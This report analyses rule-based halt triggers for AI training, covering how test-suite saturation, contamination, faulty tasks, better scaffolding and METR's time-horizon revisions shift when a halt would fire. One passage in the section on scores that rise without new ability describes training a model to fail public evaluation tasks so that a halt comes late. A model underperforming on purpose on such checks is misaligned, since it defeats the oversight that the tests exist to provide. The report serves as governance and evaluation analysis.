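# Frozen and revisable test suites in rule-based AI halt triggers

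## What a rule-based halt trigger is and why the version of its test matters

A rule-based halt trigger is a rule that requires the training or deployment of an AI model to stop when a measurement reaches a stated value, called the threshold. The measurement usually comes from a test suite, which is a set of tasks together with the instructions for running and scoring them. People decide what result would be dangerous enough to require a halt when they write the rule, so applying it later only requires running the test and checking the result against the threshold.

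Such rules are one kind of what policy writers call if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a certain precaution if its models turn out to have a certain ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire" for an ability that could pose serious catastrophic risks and so would trigger strong and possibly costly countermeasures. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this sort, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write similar ones.

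A halt is only one possible consequence in an if-then rule, and most existing rules require less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company frameworks as naming in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards and linking test results to decisions about development or deployment. People in the company still make those decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that crosses a threshold of training computation takes on extra duties but is not banned from training.

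Proposals come closer to a true halt. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain research and development whenever one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the result and pause related work too, and they all resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. In the first of the scheme's four versions, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

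More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He also proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published his company's own figures and listed three drawbacks of using perplexity as the basis for a limit.

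Some proposals measure capabilities for a purpose other than halting. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government measure frontier capabilities and use the results to adjust how much computing power companies must set aside for safety work. Other proposals can work without a capability test. *AI breakout time* lists ways to define a pause, including freezing each company at its present level and capping the number of AI chips each may hold.

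A developer can also stop without any trigger. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily put off pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns.

### Why drafters want an automatic rule

Automatic rules are attractive partly because they are fast. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" that would block training runs above a ceiling on computation. They favour computation because anyone can count it and because a limit on it acts early, before uncontrollable capabilities emerge. They also consider finer measures, such as how fast a computing cluster moves data in and out of memory, which would give a regulator more information about what the cluster can do. They decide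 against using these as a trigger because they are complex and vary too much to give a clear signal. They accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a limit that people won't dispute.

Predictability matters as much, especially when the parties disagree about the future. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that people with very different beliefs about AI progress can agree to if-then commitments. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year can sign the same promise as someone who doesn't expect it this century, because the second person expects the promise to require no action for decades. Rivals need predictability even more than allies do. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* says a meaningful pause would require agreement among several well-resourced labs, plus rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts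 it and who oversees it. A company might stop when a model crosses a threshold that it and a competitor had both accepted beforehand, but it is unlikely to stop just because the competitor is worried about the latest model.

Then there is pressure. By the time a test result arrives, the developer has spent the money on the training run and a competitor may be close behind. A judgement made at that moment will probably lean towards carrying on. A rule written two years earlier moves the judgement to a time when nobody knows exactly whom it will hurt. The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to a company threshold on just these grounds: no outside evaluator checks it, and its central term, "generational improvement", has no working definition. The suggested replacement fits in a line. Development should halt when the time horizon measured by the evaluation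 group METR crosses two months, with an independent body doing the evaluating. (A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time.)

All this holds only for dangers that someone thought to measure. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger because a test for known dangers can't detect an unknown one. Pachocki concedes something similar about the capabilities he expects next: "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

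### The parts of a trigger

The rule "stop training if a model scores 60% on test T" has six parts: the capability the drafters fear, the test that stands in for it, the conditions under which evaluators run the test, how they score the results, the threshold, and the consequence.

The drafters may be worried about a model that can carry out AI research on its own, but the sentence doesn't mention that capability and uses T as a substitute. Researchers call the fit between a test and the capability it stands for construct validity. Open Philanthropy explains this as high scores going with high real-world performance and low scores with low. The fit is often loose. METR (2026) notes that every task in its own suite is self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It adds that nobody has defined very precisely the wider population of tasks from which the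 suite comes, so different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends. A two-month threshold would fall well within the range where this uncertainty applies.

Running conditions cover the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing power a model gets during a test. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance. An older case cited by Open Philanthropy shows how much these conditions can matter. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, first came out, the leading models scored under 2%. OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%. It was a newer model, but it also used much more computation per problem, and OpenAI ran the test itself and had access to the benchmark. Nobody can tell from the two scores alone how much of the rise came from the model itself.

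The way a test is scored can keep a trigger from ever firing. METR considers what it would take to measure a 99% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 99 times in 100. If a small share of the tasks were broken, scores could top out at 98%, and the method would put every model's 99% time horizon at zero. A halt rule based on that figure would never apply to any model, however capable. Scoring also affects limits based on perplexity. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Several people replied that adjusting for this is easy. That may be true, but someone still has to choose the adjustment, and that choice determines which developer reaches the limit first.

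People argue in public about the threshold but tend to leave the consequence vague. "Stop training" could apply to this model or every model, and to only the first stage of training or the later stages too. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether a limit on perplexity, which applies to the first stage, would leave developers free to do whatever they liked afterwards.

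A rule's wording can stay the same while the test it relies on changes. Suppose the test suite T has 200 tasks and an unchanged model solves 114 of them.

| What changes | Tasks solved | Score | Result at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 114 of 200 | 57% | Training continues |
| Evaluators remove 12 faulty tasks, all of which the model had failed | 114 of 188 | 60.6% | Training stops |
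| Evaluators swap 20 easy tasks that it solved for 20 hard ones that it fails | 94 of 200 | 47% | Training continues |
| Evaluators allow more attempts, and it solves nine more tasks | 123 of 200 | 61.5% | Training stops |

Each of these changes is ordinary test maintenance that a careful evaluator might do in good faith. After the swap in the third row, the model would have to solve 26 more tasks before the rule applied, rather than six.

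### Frozen and revisable suites

A frozen suite stays at the single version named in the rule for as long as the rule lasts. A revisable suite is one that a person or body, called the reviser, may change without remaking the rule. The reviser may have the power to change the scoring and the threshold as well as the tasks.

Lawyers have long faced the same choice, because regulations often borrow technical standards written by other bodies. Canadian regulations alone contain more than 5,000 such references, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *Guidelines for Incorporating Standards by Reference in Regulations* (2018). A static reference names a dated edition. For example, a rule that underground fuel tanks must meet standard CAN/ULC-S603-14 refers to the 2014 edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until the regulator amends the rule. The guidelines describe such text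 as "essentially frozen". A dynamic reference, which Canadians call ambulatory, incorporates the standard "as amended from time to time", so each new edition becomes law without an amendment to the regulation.

A small difference in wording can determine whether a reference includes later amendments. Under South Africa's *Standards Act, 2008*, a law that cites a national standard by title and number includes later amendments unless it also gives the year or edition number. Other jurisdictions state explicitly whether later changes apply. Section 130.500 of the Illinois rules on incorporation by reference excludes "any later amendments or editions", while section 22003 of California's Government Code extends its references to federal law to all amendments "now or hereafter made".

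Halt triggers mostly come from people who are not writing statutes, and they tend not to specify a version of the test. The two-month proposal specifies METR's time horizon but not an edition of METR's tasks. On the South African reading, that is a dynamic reference, so METR could change what the rule requires by changing its suite, even without intending to. This remains true if an independent body runs the evaluation, as long as it uses whatever suite is current.

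Some Canadian provinces recognise a halfway form, the semi-ambulatory reference, which treats an amendment to a standard differently from a new edition of it. Applied to AI tests, this might let repairs take effect automatically while a new suite waited for approval. However, even a repair can stop a training run, as the second row of the table shows.

### Stale tests and powerful revisers

The Canadian guidelines recommend a dynamic reference where technology moves quickly, since a static one would soon be out of date, and a static reference where future versions might materially affect the purpose of the regulation. Tests of AI capability fit both descriptions, so the advice conflicts. The guidelines also require static references wherever a regulation cites a particular clause or table, because the numbering may change between editions. A threshold of 60% has the same weakness as a clause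 number, since it has a definite meaning only for the edition of the test it was chosen for.

If the rule fixes the test, models eventually improve until they all score near the top and the test no longer separates them, which is known as saturation. If the rule lets the test change, whoever changes it also decides how capable a model must be before a halt is triggered. *References to standards in regulations*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, lists as an advantage of referring to standards that technical progress then requires changes only to the standards, not to the regulations. This is convenient for most products, but with a halt trigger it means that a technical committee or a company can make the decisive change without a vote on the rule.

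Legal systems have put some limits on this danger. Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, raises the legal prohibitions on dynamic references at the start of a discussion of how American agencies update their references. In Canada, a speaker at a parliamentary committee said that a department cannot use a dynamic reference to a text it alone controls (openparliament.ca, 2014). Otherwise the department could change its own regulation by editing that text. A developer that writes both its safety policy and the tests behind it is in much the same position.

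A simpler measurement does not remove the problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose computation partly for its objectivity, yet they accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed ceiling obsolete, and they suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. The panel would base its revisions on a broad suite of capability tests, moving the ceiling when a model reaches a given performance with less computation than its predecessors needed. They leave the choice of tests to further research. Someone would therefore still have to revise the tests, but this would happen one step further from the trigger and would probably be harder for outsiders to see.

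*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria of an evaluation, where today they may only get to validate what the company has picked. It also recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. The drafter of a halt trigger could apply the second idea by having its test expire once scores bunch near the top. The drafter would then have to decide whether training may continue until a new test is in place. If it may, the developer gains from any delay in agreeing on that test. If training must stop, the delay causes a halt that no measurement has triggered, and anyone able to hold up the new test can prolong it.

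## How a frozen test suite stops measuring what it was chosen for

A halt trigger can use a test in two ways. Under a fire-on-high rule, a high score is evidence of danger, so work stops once a model reaches, say, 60%. Under a rule-out rule, a low score is evidence of safety, so work may continue only while models stay under 60%. Both rules stop work at the same score, but they need different tests. A fire-on-high rule needs tasks so hard that only a dangerous model could do them. A rule-out rule needs tasks that any dangerous model would surely be able to do, so that failing them shows the danger is absent. Those tasks are easier, and a model that passes them may or may not be dangerous.

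Most defects in a frozen suite inflate scores, which stops work too early under either rule, or depress them, which stops it too late or never. The effect of saturation, however, depends on which rule the drafters wrote.

### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on saturation by taking the five best models and comparing the gap between first and fifth with the statistical noise:

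R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index is 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%. The standard error is then about 8 points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation.

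That "nearly half" is less firm than it sounds, because it depends on how the noise is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't look healthy just because they are large. With all 1,000 questions counted, the index in the example drops from 0.79 to about 0.0005, which is very low. When they made this change for every benchmark, the ranking barely moved, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models stuck at 40% can look as saturated as five at 95%.

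Older benchmarks seem more likely to be saturated. The saturated share rose from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five, though the trend was not statistically significant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference in Akhtar and colleagues' data, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to support a firm conclusion.

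A halt rule, however, only has to determine whether a model is above a threshold, not rank the best models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a task as most discriminating when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models, so a fixed set of tasks becomes less informative as those models improve. But a frozen suite with plenty of tasks close to the threshold in difficulty can still show which models are above it for years after the best ones have passed it.

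A fire-on-high rule with a well-placed threshold still fires at the right time, but every later model trips it too. Those models all score within a few points of each other, so the suite can't show which ones are only just over the threshold. The halt stays on until someone repeals it or accepts other evidence for lifting it. If the drafters set the threshold too low, later scores won't reveal the mistake.

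Under a rule-out rule, saturation removes the only evidence that allowed work to continue. Something close to this happened in February 2026. Anthropic's policy set a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required strong security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own, but not a halt. Anthropic had chosen benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached those scores. The company relied instead on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

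METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that staff could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%". Five of the 16 staff first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated research. Under a strict rule-out rule, none of this evidence would have counted, and the work would have had to stop because the scores were too high.

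### An estimate of 5 to 66 hours

METR's own suite was running out of sufficiently hard tasks at the same time. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths, so it needs some long tasks that the model fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

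The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A rule that halted training at a 24-hour time horizon, judged by the central estimate, would have let Opus 4.6 through even though the interval ran well past the limit. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

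This is a problem for the proposal to halt AI development at a horizon of two months. Two months of full-time work is roughly 350 hours, while the hardest tasks in the suite that Lee describes take people about 30 hours. A rule tied to that version would depend on extrapolating the curve to more than ten times the length of the longest task. The halt might never come, or one odd result on the longest tasks might trigger it. METR can write longer tasks, and it has enlarged its suite before, but new tasks wouldn't count under a rule that names a frozen version. The perplexity limit that Pachocki favours has no comparable ceiling.

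### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

A score leaves out most of what happens during a test. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a team from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether the omitted information could help once scores had reached the top. The team simulated saturation retrospectively, using existing models and benchmarks. It used seven or eight models from one half-year as references and eight from the next as targets, and its main results cover targets from late 2025 and early 2026. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it.

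The team then kept only the transcripts of saturated tasks that each model had answered correctly. Every model then had a perfect score, so any remaining information was in how it had reached its answers. Four methods used these transcripts to predict how capable each target would be on the harder tasks. The team measured that capability with item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from which models solved which tasks.

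The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares the transcripts of two models and judges which is more capable. Its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The other methods scored transcripts one at a time, converted them into numerical summaries of their text, or measured simple features such as length. Their errors ranged from 0.86 to 1.01, and none was reliably better than the baseline overall. Pairwise judging did best in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. Its gains in maths and science were not statistically significant.

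The baseline was easy to beat, though, because it predicted that every new model would have the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better. A baseline that added the usual half-year's improvement would have been harder to beat.

The method also failed badly for early 2025, the first period in which the targets included models trained to reason at length before answering. In maths, it underestimated all five of these reasoning models, with an error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. This is the worst kind of mistake for a halt rule, because it delays the halt just when a new training method has produced a jump in ability. Reading transcripts may well keep a rule-out test useful for longer during steady progress, but a drafter would be unwise to rely on it alone.

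### Scores that rise without new ability

Contamination inflates scores, so it triggers a halt too early. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, shows how hard it is to avoid. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which was never clearly specified in the instructions. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about roughly when that setting was introduced.

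Developers can also train for a test without seeing its answers. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and the model scored 94% on the private ones. It scored 69% on ARC-AGI-2, for which it had no special training. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, so training can explain only part of the gap.

Developers usually want high scores, but a halt rule triggered by high scores gives them a reason to want low ones. If the tasks are public, a developer could train a model to fail them, or leave out the data that would help with them, while the model kept most of the ability the drafters feared. The halt would then come late or never. A frozen suite makes this easier because the tasks don't change while the developer works on them.

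### Faulty tasks

Some tests have a ceiling below 100%. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. A rule that halted training at 95% on MMLU would never fire.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found that 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. One required a function name that the instructions never gave. If nobody can pass the faulty tasks and the rest are sound, the highest honest score is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Only a model that had memorised some of the hidden requirements could then trigger a halt rule with a threshold of 90%.

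Checks can also be too lenient, which triggers the halt earlier. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger checks for the same benchmark. The stronger checks rejected about 20% of the previously accepted solutions from the 30 leading entries.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026. By October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had repaired or removed 480 of the original suite's 731 public tasks. A drafter who followed the recommendation and froze the new suite at once would have locked in the faulty tasks.

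Even a sound task can break without anyone editing it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. Its makers reviewed it heavily before release, yet *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 28 tasks. Twelve of these had "task drift", meaning that a software package, website or online service they relied on had changed since the release. Drift can make a task impossible, so scores on a frozen suite may fall over the years and delay the halt. Repairing all 28 tasks changed the scores of individual systems by up to 12 points.

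### Better elicitation

People keep finding better ways to run the same model. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points more with Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, than with the benchmark's baseline agent. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the usual time, most of the gap closed, which means much of the difference was in speed rather than ability.

Anthropic saw a larger effect in one internal test, where an experimental scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. Some employees it surveyed thought the model might already be close to the AI R&D-4 threshold with good enough scaffolding.

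If a halt rule freezes the instructions for running the tasks along with the tasks themselves, its scores will fall behind what users can get from the same model, and the halt will come too late. If it freezes only the tasks, evaluators can change the result by improving their tools. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026. After such an upgrade, a model that was safely below a halt threshold in January could cross it, and its developer might already have released it by then.

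### Dangers outside the suite

A halt trigger can't respond to an ability that no task in its test suite measures. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic's testers also saw abilities that none of the company's cyber tests captured, including some they had expected to appear later. The company's policy had no formal cyber threshold, so these findings triggered no automatic response. A trigger based on a frozen cyber suite would also have missed the new abilities, because the suite would have had no tasks for them.

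A score in one field is also a poor guide to ability in another. METR found that time horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. The dangerous case would be a field in which models are much more capable than they are at software, because a software suite would not detect it.

Drafters may also test for the wrong ability. METR objected that Anthropic's threshold concerned the full automation of research, whereas AI could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction. Even a perfect test for full automation would not detect that speedup.

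### The case for freezing

Freezing a test suite still has advantages, most plainly that it keeps scores comparable over time. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Lee can compare these scores directly because they come from the same exam. Humanity's Last Exam, a later benchmark, is harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. The repairs to Terminal-Bench changed the scores of 19 systems but left their ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.958. That is good enough for ranking systems, but a halt threshold depends on the score itself. Buchanan and colleagues favour continual repair, with numbered versions and a public record of every change, and a drafter could freeze one of those versions.

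A frozen suite also gives developers advance notice, because a developer that knows the exact test can run it throughout training and see a halt coming before it has spent the whole budget. Sarma and colleagues want something similar for government planning, with concrete triggers tied to observable indicators. But published tasks tend to end up in training data. Esposito and Zhang recommend protected, continually refreshed tasks and public procedures. A frozen suite could keep its tasks secret without refreshing them. A trusted evaluator would hold the tasks, and developers would see only samples, the scoring rules and the threshold. Developers would get less warning, but it would also be harder for them to train a model to fail.

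Freezing a suite also makes it harder for companies to lobby for changes to it. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls benchmarks has power over the public story of AI progress. That control matters more when a benchmark can trigger a halt, since removing a dozen faulty tasks can decide whether a company's training run continues. If the suite is frozen, a company that wants a different result has to seek a change to the rule itself, which is harder to do quietly. Companies can still lobby the drafters who choose the suite, and someone still has to deal with tasks that break because of drift. Choosing tasks that don't depend on outside websites or services would reduce this breakage.

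These advantages suit a fire-on-high rule best, if its drafters would rather stop too early than too late. Under a rule-out rule, no new model can get permission once models outgrow the frozen test, so the signatories have in effect agreed, perhaps without noticing, to a moratorium with an unknown starting date.

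## How changing the tests moves the threshold: METR's time horizons

METR has revised its time-horizon measurements several times since 2025 to improve them, and has published figures from before and after the changes. These figures show how changing the tests would affect a halt trigger whose threshold stayed the same. Any such trigger is hypothetical, because no training run has to stop when a model reaches a given number of hours on METR's suite. METR (2026) said its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

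### How METR computes a time horizon

To measure how long the tasks take people, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and recorded more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of two and a half. The researchers had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths.

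Each model then attempts each task about eight times in the original study and six in METR's more recent procedure. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the cutoff for passing close to what a person would achieve.

METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When a task has length h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's record of passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two cuts the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

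Suppose h is 120 minutes and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A rule that says "time horizon" without giving a success rate therefore leaves its threshold ambiguous by about the same factor.

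The result also depends on whose working time is used. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 180 minutes would take a maintainer 10 to 36 minutes.

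Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. Suppose a suite has 30 such tasks, and evaluators replace five that GPT-5 always fails with five that it always passes. Its success rate on those 30 tasks goes from about 50% to about 67%, which raises the fitted horizon even though neither the model nor the length of the tasks has changed.

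### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025 the suite was running short of hard tasks. METR (2026) reported that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) to replace the original version (TH1).

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, taking the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept. Of these, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or let models get the score without doing the task. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

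| Model | TH1, minutes (interval) | TH1.1, minutes (interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
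| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The new suite gave tighter estimates for the strongest models. The top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

The revision lowered the time horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones by differing amounts, so no single factor converts a TH1 figure into a TH1.1 figure. This complicates converting a threshold from one suite to the other. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

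The fall in the GPT-4 figures may mean less than it seems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks of about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks of about two minutes. Both GPT-4 versions have horizons in that range on either suite, so a small difference in measured success can shift their horizons a lot. By the same analysis, raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A halt threshold of ten minutes would therefore be very sensitive to the choice of tasks.

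METR had no rigid criteria for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It judged the better suite to be worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". A research group can reasonably accept that change, but the parties to a halt rule would have agreed on a threshold for the old quantity.

### A halt line at 180 minutes

Suppose a rule had required a halt once METR's central estimate of a model's 50% time horizon reached 180 minutes. GPT-5 is below that threshold on TH1, at 138 minutes, and above it on TH1.1, at 214. If the rule applied to each developer separately and used TH1, it would have stopped only Anthropic at the start of 2026, because of Opus 4.5. OpenAI's best TH1 result was 173 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With TH1.1, the rule would have stopped OpenAI as well.

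Changing the suite also changes the date of the first halt. METR added GPT-5 to its results in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in December. On TH1, Opus 4.5 was the first model to cross the threshold. On TH1.1, GPT-5 was the first among the models METR re-estimated, so the halt would have come about four and a half months earlier if the new suite had existed then. But METR published the new figure in January 2026, when people had been using GPT-5 for months. The drafters would have needed to say whether such a late finding requires a developer to withdraw the model or only to stop work on its successors.

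It is statistically uncertain whether GPT-5 crossed the threshold on either suite, because both of its intervals contain 180. A drafter worried about false alarms could require the lower bound of the interval to reach 180. No model in METR's January table would then have triggered a halt on either suite, though Opus 4.5 came close on the new one, with a lower bound of 170. A drafter more worried about missing a dangerous model could use the upper bound instead. The first halt would then have come with Grok 4 in July 2025 on the old suite, but with o3 in April on the new one, because o3's upper bound rose from 165 to 201.

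At the low end of the scale, the revision would have lifted a halt triggered by a five-minute time horizon, because the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was above five minutes on TH1 but is below it on the revised suite, TH1.1.

### Separating tasks, software and statistics

When METR changed the tasks, it also changed the software that runs the tests, from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the switch, METR ran three models in both frameworks on both task suites. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

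| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Changing only the tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Changing only the software, from Vivaria to Inspect, lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. METR concludes that most of the revision comes from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software.

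An effect that is small on average can still matter for one model. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, so a rule that halts work at 150 minutes would have applied only after the move to Inspect. The rise may be due to chance, since METR found statistically significant differences for only two of the five models it compared on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3, and both did better in Vivaria. But a rule based on the central estimate would still have halted work on Sonnet 4.5.

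A time horizon can also change even if the tests stay the same. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, a technique called regularization. METR later called the penalty a mistake. It made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and a curve that falls too gently from those high success rates reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

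GPT-5's time horizon on TH1.1 is 214 minutes. A 16% cut would bring it just below 180 minutes, and a 20% cut would bring it to 171. GPT-5's actual correction may have been smaller than 20%, but a correction of that size could move a model that was over a halt threshold in January back under it in March, without anyone running the model again.

In the note explaining the correction, a METR researcher also tried other reasonable ways to analyse Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the suite's upper limit. That horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Most of the gap came from a few public machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and the researcher thought the high scores seemed legitimate.

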